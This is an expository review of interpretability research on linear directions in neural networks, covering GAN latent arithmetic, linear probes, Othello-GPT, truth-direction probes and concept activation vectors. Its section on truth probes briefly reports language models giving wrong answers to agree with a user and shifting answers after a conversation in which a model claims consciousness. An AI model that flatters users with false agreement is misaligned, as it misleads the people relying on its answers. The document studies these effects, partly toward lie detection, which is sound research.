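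The directions for age, gender and glasses overlapped. The age and gender directions had a cosine of 0.49, and making a face older tended to make it male. The two attributes had a correlation of 0.42 among the generated faces, so the overlap largely reflected the images, and through them the training photographs. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted from the age direction, n₁, its projection on the gender direction, n₂. The result, n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂, or n₁ − 0.49n₂ in this case, is perpendicular to the gender direction, and moving along it aged faces without making them male.

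The correction failed in StyleGAN, a GAN that first converts the random vector into a second latent vector, in a space called W. The age direction in W was almost perpendicular to the glasses direction, so there was almost nothing to subtract, but moving along the age direction still added glasses. Shen and colleagues think the model had learned age and glasses as one coupled style. The geometry of W may also have contributed, because two scores with perpendicular directions are uncorrelated if the entries of the latent vector are uncorrelated and equally variable, and the entries in W need not meet these conditions. A cosine of zero between two directions therefore doesn't guarantee that editing one attribute leaves the other unchanged.

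### How far a direction can be pushed

Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, looked for directions that zoom, shift or recolour an image. They needed no labels, because a program can make these edits automatically. For each edit, they searched for a vector w such that adding αw to an image's latent vector came closest, on average over many images, to editing the image by the amount α. The GAN they used, BigGAN, generates images of a thousand kinds of object, and they used the same vector for all of them.

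The vectors changed images as intended, but only within limits. A cat grew as the latent vector moved along the zoom direction, then stopped growing, and a pizza did not rotate at all. One vector turned red sports cars blue but left fire engines red, presumably because nearly all fire engines in the training photographs are red. Across 100 kinds of object, how far a direction could shift an attribute correlated with how much that attribute varied in the training photographs. The correlations ranged from 0.28 for horizontal shifts to 0.59 for brightness, so variety in the data explains only part of the limit.

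Jahanian and colleagues also trained curved paths, whose direction depends on the current position, and got results similar to those from straight paths. They took this as a sign that GANs learn to make such changes roughly linear without being trained to do so. *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (2020) found that images deteriorated along long straight paths, while its own curved paths still led to meaningful images at that length.

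In all these studies, researchers chose a concept first and then looked for its direction. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) found directions first and named them after looking at their effects. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most, on StyleGAN's W space. Holding the first 8 of 512 components fixed and randomising the rest kept a cat's pose and changed its appearance, while randomising only those 8 did the opposite. For comparison, eight random directions had almost no effect. The first components carry the most variation by definition, which explains part of the contrast with random directions but not the clean split between pose and appearance.

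Many of the components mixed several concepts. One combined head rotation with gender, and another made a car sportier but also put it on an open road. Others worked only on some faces. The "wrinkles" direction aged adults but had no significant effect on a child. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan re-examined these components in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization* (2023). They found that the directions could be highly entangled, and that independent component analysis, a related technique, separated the effects better.

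### Diffusion and flow models

Diffusion models, which have largely replaced GANs, start from pure noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps, so it is less obvious than with GANs where to do the arithmetic. The starting noise is one candidate, but *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) describes the space of noisy images as warped. Another candidate is the narrowest layer of the denoising network, known as h-space. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) credits Kwon and colleagues with showing that a direction in h-space has the same effect on different images, that its length sets the strength of the effect, and that several directions can be added together.

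Haas and colleagues took the difference between the h-space activations of a smiling and an unsmiling person and added it to a new face at every step, which made the new face smile. They also compared principal components with random directions of the same length. The components changed pose or gender, whereas random directions barely changed the image at first and then ruined it as the strength increased, so the effect depended on the direction as well as the size of the change. However, they showed only a selection of the components, so it is unclear how many had no clear meaning.

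Some work on text-to-image models applies the arithmetic to word embeddings again. *ELROND* (2026) adds a direction to the embedding of one word in the prompt, so that different objects in a scene can be edited separately. *SCALEX* (2025) argues that directions in text embeddings mostly reflect patterns of language and reveal little about the image model's own latent space. Similar methods exist for other architectures. *Attribute Token Arithmetic* (2026) subtracts one learned direction from another in models that generate images as a sequence of tokens, and reports that the resulting attributes transfer between kinds of object. *Unfolding Generative Flows with Koopman Operators* (2025) computes smile and glasses vectors for flow models, which carry noise to an image along a learned path. These vectors are again differences of means, but they are computed in a space built to make the generation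 process linear, so they are weak evidence that such structure arises by itself.

Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, examined what lies between the two ends of a direction. They gave the text-to-image model FLUX.1 prompts that differed only in one phrase, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, and started each set from the same noise. This produced the matched pairs that earlier face studies mostly lacked. The activations for the middle phrases lay well off the straight line between the ends. When the researchers moved along a line, the hair kept its original form at first, then changed abruptly to the target form.

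A curve fitted to all five stages gave smoother changes and lowered the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far a set of generated images departs from a reference set, from 47.9 to 28.6. The curve also did better on later stages that Butt and colleagues had withheld from the fitting, which matters because a curve can always fit at least as closely as a line. Straight directions did reach both ends, so the failure is in the assumption that moving halfway along a vector gives half as much of the concept.

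### What smoothness can and cannot explain

The pictures could show that the structure of word vectors recurs in a very different kind of model. Alternatively, the researchers may have displayed their successes from a space in which training makes almost every point a plausible face and nearby points similar faces.

A generator is a smooth function, so a small enough step in any direction changes the image roughly in proportion to the step. For any one face, some direction will therefore increase the smile. Smoothness also explains why the result of a sum looks like a face, provided the vector has a normal length. It does not explain why the same vector should add a smile to different faces, because each face could need a different vector. Transfer between faces is therefore the informative result, and the 2015 paper illustrated it with a few examples.

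Later work properly tested whether the same direction works across different faces. A single flat boundary sorted hundreds of thousands of random faces by pose too well for every face to have needed its own direction. VGG-19 also provides useful evidence, because its training did not impose a distribution on its activations or require them to produce images. The selection of test images remains a problem for claims about concepts in general, because most of the tests used faces, usually in aligned photographs. A smile changes the same part of every aligned picture, which makes a shared vector much easier to find than it would be for objects in arbitrary positions.

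The first reading is therefore right for a limited set of visual attributes, over moderate distances. This does not show that the structure has the same cause as in word vectors, since a GAN trained on photographs has no word counts to derive it from. Radford and colleagues took the procedure and a reason to try it from the word-vector work. The evidence that it works on images had to come from experiments on images, most of which were done several years later.

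## What did linear probes of network layers add?

The work on generated images began with word vectors, but linear probes have a different origin. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced them in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to measure how useful each layer of an image classifier is for the network's own task. The paper does not mention word vectors or cite any work on them, and linear classifiers had already been a standard tool for decades.

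### Usable information, layer by layer

To probe a layer, Alain and Bengio ran images through a network, recorded the layer's activation h for each image, and trained a separate linear classifier, with one set of weights per class, to predict the image's class from h alone. They trained the probes without changing the network, and compared them to thermometers that take readings in many places at once.

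Alain and Bengio motivated their probes with an argument from information theory. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so it cannot contain more information about the image than that layer did, but it can make the information easier to use. They illustrated this with a photograph of a lion next to the same file printed as rows of digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but nobody could quickly recognise the lion from them. The last layer of a classifier is itself linear, so training directly pushes the classes to be linearly separable there. Any linear separability in earlier layers is a by-product, which the probes measured. Alain and Bengio also kept the probes linear because training a linear classifier is a convex problem, so it cannot get stuck in a poor solution.

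In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, a probe on the input pixels was wrong 99% of the time, and a probe near the end of the network was wrong 31% of the time. Across the 16 blocks in between, the error fell at every step but one. Part of this drop could be an artefact, because each channel of a layer was pooled into a single number, so the earliest probes had 256 inputs and the last ones had 2,048. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% over six blocks that all had 1,024 channels, so the trend does not depend on the extra inputs.

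In another experiment, which matters more for later work, they trained probes on a small network for handwritten digits before training the network itself. Passing the images through layers with random weights cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. Random layers mix their inputs in many ways, and some of the mixtures happen to help a linear classifier. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence of what a network has learned unless someone has also probed an untrained copy.

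The weights that a probe assigns to one class form a direction, but Alain and Bengio reported only error rates and did not examine these directions. Their results support the classifier claim only for the labels the networks were trained on. They noted that a probe could also predict other labels, and so test whether a layer contains information about any factor a researcher cares about. The next section covers concept activation vectors, which use the weights themselves.

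### Sentences and parse trees

Language researchers were asking that question at about the same time. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field, finds the influence of word analogies mainly in methods that add vectors to activations, and describes probing as a separate line of work that extracted linguistic information from networks' internal states. In early studies, Adi and colleagues and Conneau and colleagues trained classifiers to predict properties of a sentence, such as its length or word order, from the single vector that a network computes for it. Some of these classifiers were small neural networks. The researchers wanted to know what information the vectors contained rather than whether it was encoded linearly.

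Linearity had a clearer purpose in the structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning (2019) used to look for grammar. A dependency tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on. In "the cat chased mice", "the" depends on "cat", and both "cat" and "mice" depend on "chased". The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "the" and "mice" are three apart. Hewitt and Manning looked for a matrix B that makes the squared length of B(h − h′) close to the tree distance between any two words with activations h and h′.

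Squared lengths suit trees because each link can have its own direction, perpendicular to the others. If "chased" is at (0, 0, 0), "cat" at (1, 0, 0), "the" at (1, 1, 0) and "mice" at (0, 0, 1), then the difference between "the" and "mice" is (1, 1, −1). Its squared length is 3, which is the number of links between the two words in the tree. The squared length also equals the number of links for every other pair. The probe applies a linear map and then measures distance, so it matches none of the four claims about concepts as directions, and no single vector stands for "subject" or "object".

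Lee and colleagues stress that Hewitt and Manning chose a linear map to keep the probe from learning to parse sentences by itself, rather than to support a hypothesis about networks. A powerful enough probe could work out the parse tree from the identities of the words, so its success would show only that the activations contain the words. A linear map is much less able to do this, so its success is stronger evidence that the network itself represents the tree.

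A linear probe that recovers grammar shows that a linear map is enough for a certain accuracy. It doesn't establish that the network stores grammar linearly, because a researcher who has tried only linear maps cannot tell whether another kind would do better. Lee and colleagues report that White and colleagues (2021) later replaced the linear map with a nonlinear one and recovered grammatical structure more accurately in several languages.

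### What the probe learned and what the network learned

Even a linear probe has thousands of weights and can memorise a lot. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks. They gave each distinct word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the probe to predict it. No network could have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy and random labels with 92%, while a weaker probe scores 95% and 70%. The first probe has a selectivity of 5 points and the weaker one 25, so the weaker probe's result is better evidence about the network despite its lower accuracy.

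A control task tests the probe's capacity, and a network with random weights shows how much the architecture and the input provide without training. Researchers need both comparisons. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that, without proper experimental design, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones.

Some researchers objected to weak probes on principle. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, Pimentel and colleagues argued that a more powerful probe gives a better estimate of whether information is present at all. On this view, a linear probe tests only whether the information is present in a form that is easy to read. Voita and Titov proposed measuring not just a probe's accuracy but also the effort needed to achieve it, for example the amount of training data. These proposals treat accessibility as a matter of degree, which accuracy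 alone does not show.

None of this substitutes for an intervention, which can erase the information that the probe reads, as a later section describes, or replace it with different information. The best-known experiment to combine probes, random-network controls and interventions used a board game.

### Othello in black and white

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move turns over the opposing discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves. The model received only the names of squares, such as A4, and not the rules, the board or the colours of the discs. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, it predicted an illegal next move only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation could not explain this, because the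 error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02% for a copy trained after all games with one of the four possible opening moves had been removed.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did little better on the trained network than on a random one, but probes with two layers recovered the board almost perfectly. The team concluded that the network represents the board, and does so nonlinearly "in an essential way".

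To test whether the network used this board, they adjusted its activations until the two-layer probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, the predictions averaged 0.12 mistakes, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The method also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, where the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

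*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by whether it was black or white. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy, trained network | Accuracy, random network |
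|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 79.6% | 71–73% |
| Two layers | Black, white, empty | 98.3% | 74–75% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% | 34–37% |

The first two rows come from Li and colleagues and the third from Nanda and colleagues. The last figure in the third row is suspiciously low. Just over half the squares are empty on average, so a probe that always answered "empty" would score about 53%. The 71–73% in the first row is a more believable estimate of a linear probe's accuracy on a random network. The gain from training is therefore closer to 27 points than to 63, which is still large.

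A small example shows why the change of labels made such a difference. Suppose the network has one number for each occupied square, 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc then has the value 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A white disc has the opposite values, so both colours average 0 over turns and no threshold separates them. The colour is the product of this number and another that records whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot multiply two entries of an activation.

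A probe with two layers can come close to multiplying them. This may be how the nonlinear probe succeeded. If so, the probe did a conversion that the network had not done, as critics of powerful probes had feared. We can also use the example to estimate roughly how accurate the linear colour probe should be. If it identifies every empty square and guesses the colour of the rest, it is right on the 53% of squares that are empty and on half of the other 47%, or about 76% in total. Li and colleagues measured 79.6%, and Nanda and colleagues got 75% when they repeated the colour probe.

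### Did a better concept rescue the hypothesis?

Nanda and colleagues credited the linear representation hypothesis to Mikolov, Yih and Zweig's work on word vectors, and saw their own result as evidence that the hypothesis has predictive power. Word vectors were only a precedent, so evidence that the Othello network's representations were linear had to come from the network itself.

One can object that the hypothesis failed its test and was kept only because the researchers changed the concept. Lee and colleagues warn that redefining a concept after the fact can protect the hypothesis from any counterexample. Nanda and colleagues raise the same difficulty with a thought experiment in which a network computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly and squared distance linearly. Since Newton's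 law uses the square, squared distance may be the more natural feature. They concede that which features count as natural may depend on the observer.

In the Othello case, other evidence supports the new labels. The rules treat the two players alike, so whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent is more useful than its colour for predicting legal moves. Researchers can also see without training a probe that some attention heads (the components that bring in information from earlier moves) attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's.

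The interventions are even stronger evidence. Adding the probe's weight vectors to the activations at every layer changed the predicted moves to fit an altered board, with an average of 0.10 mistakes, about as good as the more elaborate nonlinear method. For removing a disc, adding the vector for "empty" left 0.02 mistakes, against 0.11 with the nonlinear method and 2.73 with no intervention. Nanda and colleagues did not report a comparison with random vectors of the same size. But random vectors would be very unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves of one particular board, so the omission matters less than it would for a less specific outcome.

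The experiment therefore supports both the classifier claim and the steering claim for "mine" and "yours" in this network. It does not confirm a general hypothesis, because researchers who keep trying new concepts until a linear probe works will count only successes. A failed linear probe refutes linearity only for the concept it was trained to predict. Redefining the concept after a failure is justified only if evidence other than the probe's accuracy supports the new concept, as the attention heads and the interventions did here.

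The network's use of the board also has limits. Late in the game, it often found the legal moves before the layer where the probes could recover the whole board, so it must have had another way to find them. Changing the board representation still changed its late-game predictions as expected, with 0.11 mistakes against 1.99. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes a further study of Othello networks of different depths. The deeper networks used the board representation in their middle layers, but the shallow ones did not use it causally.

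### Do a probe's weights work on other data?

A probe that has found a concept's direction should keep working when the topic, wording or task changes. Truth has become the usual test case, since a reliable truth direction could serve as a lie detector. Researchers mostly report results as AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

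In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", mainly using the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on plain statements but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones, meaning that they almost always scored false negations above true ones. A direction that represents whether the city and country match would produce this result, because a match makes a plain statement true and a negated one false. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same data worked on both kinds of sentence, so the choice of layer can determine whether a study finds a general truth direction.

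Probes also transferred poorly to harder statements. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on the same kind of claim about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82, so the information was present, but along a different direction. Poulis and colleagues also found that putting "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements produced truth directions almost perpendicular to the old ones.

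Studies of this kind also differ in what they count as success. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested whether generalisation across negation depends more on the language model than on the probe, and it counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation. That threshold is enough to show that a probe is not reversed, but it is far too low for a lie detector.

Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether probes for truth work across domains. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answers were correct on seven sets of questions. The probes transferred between similar sets of general-knowledge questions but mostly failed between subjects such as biology and arithmetic. Training on six sets and testing on the seventh did not solve the problem. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026),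 in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found good transfer among five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Their probes failed (AUROC about 0.55) when a model gave a wrong answer to agree with the user. But a single probe trained on all the domains did well on every one, and they concluded that a general truth direction exists alongside narrower ones.

The studies differ less in their measurements than in their conclusions. Azizian and colleagues also trained one probe on all their question sets, and it did only slightly worse than seven separate probes. It performed about as well as a probe made by adding up the seven sets of weights. They took this as a sign that the seven directions are nearly independent. If truth about cities varies along (1, 0) and truth about arithmetic along (0, 1), while the other entry stays constant within each domain, a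 probe along (1, 1) can separate true from false statements within each domain, although the network has no shared direction for truth. A jointly trained probe that works across domains may be a sum of this sort. Ying and colleagues' steering experiments give this idea some support. Moving activations along directions specific to one domain made a model more confident in correct answers, but moving them along the general direction made its performance slightly worse.

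Comparing the angles between probes can also mislead. Azizian and colleagues called directions with a cosine below 0.5 nearly perpendicular, but two random directions in their 3,584-dimensional space would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. By that standard, a cosine of 0.3 would be a strong relationship. Ordinary cosine can also understate how similar two probes are, because their weights may differ along directions in which the activations hardly vary, and those differences barely affect the probes' scores.

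Ying and colleagues replaced the ordinary cosine with one weighted by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data. For two probes with weights w and u, it is wᵀΣu divided by the square roots of wᵀΣw and uᵀΣu. It predicted almost perfectly how well probes transfer (R² = 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). This close fit is less surprising than it seems, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe whose scores correlate with those of an accurate probe must be fairly accurate too. The weighted cosine is still a useful correction for anyone who infers from a small ordinary cosine that a network has separate concepts of truth.

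Training can also change the directions. Ying and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to act as assistants. Probes for ordinary truth detected agreement with a mistaken user with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the assistant versions.

A direction can reverse within one conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues trained probes on the language model Gemma 3 27B to tell factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. Their first probe reversed as soon as the user declared an "opposite day" and the model began to give wrong answers as instructed. Adding opposite-day examples to the probe's training data gave a direction that stayed the same whether or not the model was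 following that instruction.

This direction also reversed when they replayed a conversation in which a model comes to claim that it is conscious. For questions about the model's own experience, the non-factual answers now scored as more factual, while scores for general science questions hardly changed. When the conversation was an argument between two copies of a model, the scores swung back and forth with the side the model was taking. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. The model's answers changed along with the scores, with accuracy falling from 86% to 36% on the consciousness questions but only from 99% to 95% on general questions. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations adapt to the role the model is playing.

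The reversal resembles the one in Othello, where "black" changed sign with every turn because the network was tracking "mine". Perhaps the truth probes had found a direction for "true according to the current role", which would be stable where "true" is not. The opposite-day result shows that this concept cannot simply be "the answer the user asked for". It still lacks the independent support that "mine" and "yours" had. Lampinen and colleagues measured the scores after the model had received an answer as input, so they could not directly test whether the direction had caused that answer. When they steered the model at an earlier position, the same change sometimes had opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

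## Where did concept activation vectors get their directions?

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) found a new use for the weights of linear probes. They wanted to measure, for example, how much stripes matter when an image classifier labels a photograph "zebra", without retraining the network and even if nobody had labelled stripes in its training data. They trained a linear probe to separate examples of a concept from other examples. The probe's weights form a vector perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups, which they called a concept activation vector (CAV). They called their method of using this vector testing with CAVs (TCAV).

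### From striped photographs to a score for zebras

For stripes and zebras, the procedure has five steps.

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. In one experiment, 30 pictures per concept from an image search were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network, record the activations of one layer, and train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart.
3. Scale the classifier's weights to length one. The result, v, is the CAV for stripes.
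4. For each zebra photograph x, work out how the network's score for "zebra" would change if the activation moved a tiny step along v. If f(x) is the activation and h is the rest of the network, which turns the activation into the zebra score, this sensitivity is the directional derivative

   S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v.

5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which the sensitivity is positive:

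   TCAV score = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs).

If the gradient ∇h for one photograph is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the photograph counts as positive. If 90 of 100 zebra photographs are positive, the TCAV score is 0.9.

The derivative measures how a small change in the activation along the concept's direction affects the output, which a probe's accuracy does not measure. However, it applies only to tiny steps, and the final score uses only its sign. A concept that raises the zebra score very slightly in every photograph gets a TCAV score of 1, the same as a concept that raises it a lot. If only a linear step separates the chosen layer from the class score, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so a single CAV can score only 0 or 1.

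Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even two random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random photographs each time. They keep a concept only if a two-sided t-test, with a Bonferroni correction for multiple hypotheses, shows that its average score differs from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed CAVs for "dotted" that had given high scores for zebras. But every run uses the same concept photographs, so if most of the photographs for "striped" show shirts, the CAV may mix stripes with cloth in all 500 runs and still pass the test.

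Many of their results use a variant called the relative CAV, which is trained against examples of related concepts instead of random photographs. A CAV for stripes trained against dots and meshes represents "striped rather than dotted or meshed", so its score depends on the chosen alternatives as well as on stripes.

### How Kim and colleagues checked the scores

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" first sorted images by their cosine similarity to a concept activation vector (CAV). The three striped images closest to the CAV for "CEO" were pinstripes, and the three necktie images closest to the CAV for "model women" all showed women wearing neckties. The examples are easy to understand but few, and they show that a CAV captures a concept's associations as well as the concept itself.

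TCAV also gave plausible results on two widely used image classifiers. Red mattered for fire engines, stripes mattered for zebras, and the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". But plausible results are weak evidence that the method works, because a researcher who already expects stripes to matter for zebras would accept that result from a bad method too.

A better test of TCAV requires knowing what the network relies on. Kim and colleagues wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions. They measured each network's accuracy on photographs without captions to find out what it relied on. For cabs, all four relied more on the picture than on the caption, and TCAV gave the same result. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score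 for the picture. This is the best evidence in the paper, although it covers only four small networks and one simple choice between two concepts.

They used the same networks to test saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. Fifty online workers looked at the maps and judged whether the picture or the caption had mattered more to the network. The workers were right 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. They did not see TCAV scores, so the study shows that people misread saliency maps, but it does not show that they would do better with TCAV.

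TCAV was last applied to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. At the most severe grade, TCAV scores were high for the signs doctors use. At grade 1, the score was also fairly high for a type of aneurysm that indicates a higher grade, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor consulted for the study said she would like to tell the model to give that sign less importance. The match between the score and the errors is encouraging, but nobody changed the model to see whether the errors would go away.

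### What the citations support

Kim and colleagues wrote that recent work on local linearity supported their way of finding directions, citing Alain and Bengio, Raghu and colleagues, Bau and colleagues, and Szegedy and colleagues. They credited Alain and Bengio, and Bau and colleagues, with showing that simple linear classifiers can learn meaningful directions. In their acknowledgements, they said they were partly motivated by Nicholas Carlini's work on training linear classifiers to detect concepts outside a network's own labels.

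The cited papers give less support than this suggests. Alain and Bengio trained linear classifiers but did not examine their directions. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, studied single neurons and trained no classifiers on them. They marked the image regions where a neuron fired most strongly and measured how well these regions overlapped with hand-labelled objects, textures and other concepts. They then rotated the axes of a layer at random, so that each new axis mixed all 256 neurons, and found 80% fewer distinct concepts that matched an axis. This doesn't count against CAVs, because a linear classifier works equally well after a rotation, but the paper's positive finding was about single neurons.

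Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had reached the opposite conclusion about random directions. They looked at the images with the highest dot product with a random direction and judged by eye that these had as much in common as the images that most activated a single neuron. If they were right, almost any direction would produce a convincing row of similar images, so sorting images, which Kim and colleagues used as their first check, could not show that a CAV was better than a random vector. The measurements by Bau and colleagues are more reliable because they scored the matches against labels.

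Kim and colleagues mentioned word vectors, along with generative models, only as other settings in which people had related a model's dimensions to human concepts. There was also an indirect link through Szegedy and colleagues, who had cited Mikolov's work on word vectors as reaching a "similar, but even stronger conclusion". Word vectors were a precedent in both cases, but the technique Kim and colleagues adopted was the linear classifier, and neither of the two papers they credited had shown that its weights point along a concept. If they had borrowed the arithmetic of word vectors instead, they would have averaged differences between examples, as earlier work on faces did and as later researchers proposed doing to repair the method.

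### Weights or differences of means?

Kim and colleagues describe a CAV as a vector in the direction of a concept's examples, but they compute it from the weights of a classifier. The two directions can differ because a classifier also uses its weights to cancel unrelated variation. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues had already explained this problem in brain imaging in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). They called the weights a filter and the direction along which the signal appears in the data a pattern. They warned that a surgeon who relied on a classifier's weights could cut the wrong tissue.

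*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) applied the argument to neural networks a few months before the TCAV paper. Been Kim co-wrote both papers, but the TCAV paper cites neither the earlier one nor Haufe and colleagues.

The difference matters for TCAV because the method multiplies the vector by a gradient. In the earlier example of French and English texts, the offset was (1, 0) and the classifier's weights pointed along (1, −0.8). If the gradient of some class score is (1, 1) for every input, the sensitivity is 1 along the offset and 0.2 along the weights, so both give a TCAV score of 1. If we then record the first neuron in units half the size, the offset becomes (2, 0), the weights (0.5, −0.8) and the gradient (0.5, 1). The sensitivity along the offset is still 1, but along the weights it is 0.25 − 0.8 = −0.55, so the TCAV score from the weights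 drops to 0, even though the network's outputs and the classifier's decisions haven't changed. Yao and colleagues' distinction between vectors and weights explains the drop. A gradient is the same kind of object as a set of weights, so a change of coordinates preserves its product with an offset but can change its product with other weights.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed the pattern-CAV, which uses the covariance between each neuron's activation and the concept label. With yes-or-no labels, this is the direction of the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept. To compare it with classifier weights, they made pairs of images with and without a concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion, and treated the difference between the two activations as the true direction. In every convolutional layer of the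 image-recognition network VGG16, the pattern-CAV was closer to this direction, while the classifier weights better separated images with the concept from those without it. The pattern-CAV's closeness partly follows from how the true direction was defined, since a difference of means is nearly an average of such paired differences.

Their tests of the vectors in use are more informative. They trained networks on synthetic birds whose species depended on a single part, such as the wings or the beak, with all other parts random. An accurate network has to use that part, so its TCAV score should be far from 0.5. In two of three networks, pattern-CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible and classifier weights did not. In the third, all methods did. This measure ignores whether the score is above or below 0.5, so a score of 0 would also count as a good result, even though it would mean that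 wings count against the species they define. For one image, noise in the classifier's weights did make the sensitivity to wings negative.

Pahde and colleagues also used CAVs to stop networks from relying on timestamps, which they had added to some of the melanoma photographs in the training data. They trained the networks further with a penalty on sensitivity along the CAV. In VGG16, the share of the prediction that a heat-map method attributed to the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern-CAV, but only to 54% with the best classifier-based CAV. In ResNet-18, the pattern-CAV raised accuracy on photographs with a timestamp from 54% to 73% but lowered accuracy on clean ones from 84% to 76%, a loss that the classifier-based CAVs mostly avoided.

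Pahde and colleagues note that the classifier's weights may still be better than pattern-CAVs for detecting whether a concept is present. A difference of means also includes everything else that differs on average between the two groups, which is how the "smile" vectors for faces came to include open mouths. Pattern-CAVs therefore cancel the effect of unrelated noise but not of correlated concepts, a problem Pahde and colleagues leave to future work. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that classifier-based CAVs tend to capture spurious correlations. It compares pattern-CAVs with other alternatives and adds a modification that makes the vectors independent of a concept's position in the image.

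### Other layers and related concepts

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, tested whether a CAV means the same thing in every layer. They proved that adding one vector in an early layer can have exactly the same effect, for every input, as adding another in a later layer only if the layers between them compute a linear function, possibly plus a function that repeats along the first vector. This is very unlikely in a real network. In ResNet-50, the CAVs for stripes in neighbouring layers had more similar effects than random vectors did, but even a vector optimised to reproduce the other layer's effect did not match it exactly.

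TCAV does not require exact agreement, so the practical question is how often its scores disagree across layers. For each concept and class, Nicolson and colleagues counted how many layers had a score above the average for random CAVs. They turned the count into a consistency score that is 1 if all layers are on the same side of that average and 0 if they are evenly split. The mean consistency score was 0.87 for ResNet-50 and 0.84 for networks trained on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes. Most layers therefore agreed, but the score was 0.5 or lower in 14% of cases for ResNet-50 and 23% for the other networks, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers were on the opposite side from the rest. In one case, a cross seemed to count in favour of the class "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in the next, although the classifiers for shapes were over 93% accurate in both.

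The synthetic pictures also let Nicolson and colleagues control which concepts occurred together. When colour and shape were independent, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high across layers for the class "striped triangles". When triangles were the only red shapes, "red" scored high too. They consider this misleading, because the network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles and so did not need the colour. They are probably right, but perfect accuracy does not quite prove it, since red shapes in that data were always triangles and the network could have used red as extra evidence without depending on it.

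A CAV also depends on where the concept appears in the training images. A CAV trained on stripes in the left half of the image represents stripes on the left. Nicolson and colleagues trained separate CAVs for left and right, and showed that a network treated the same concept differently depending on where it was.

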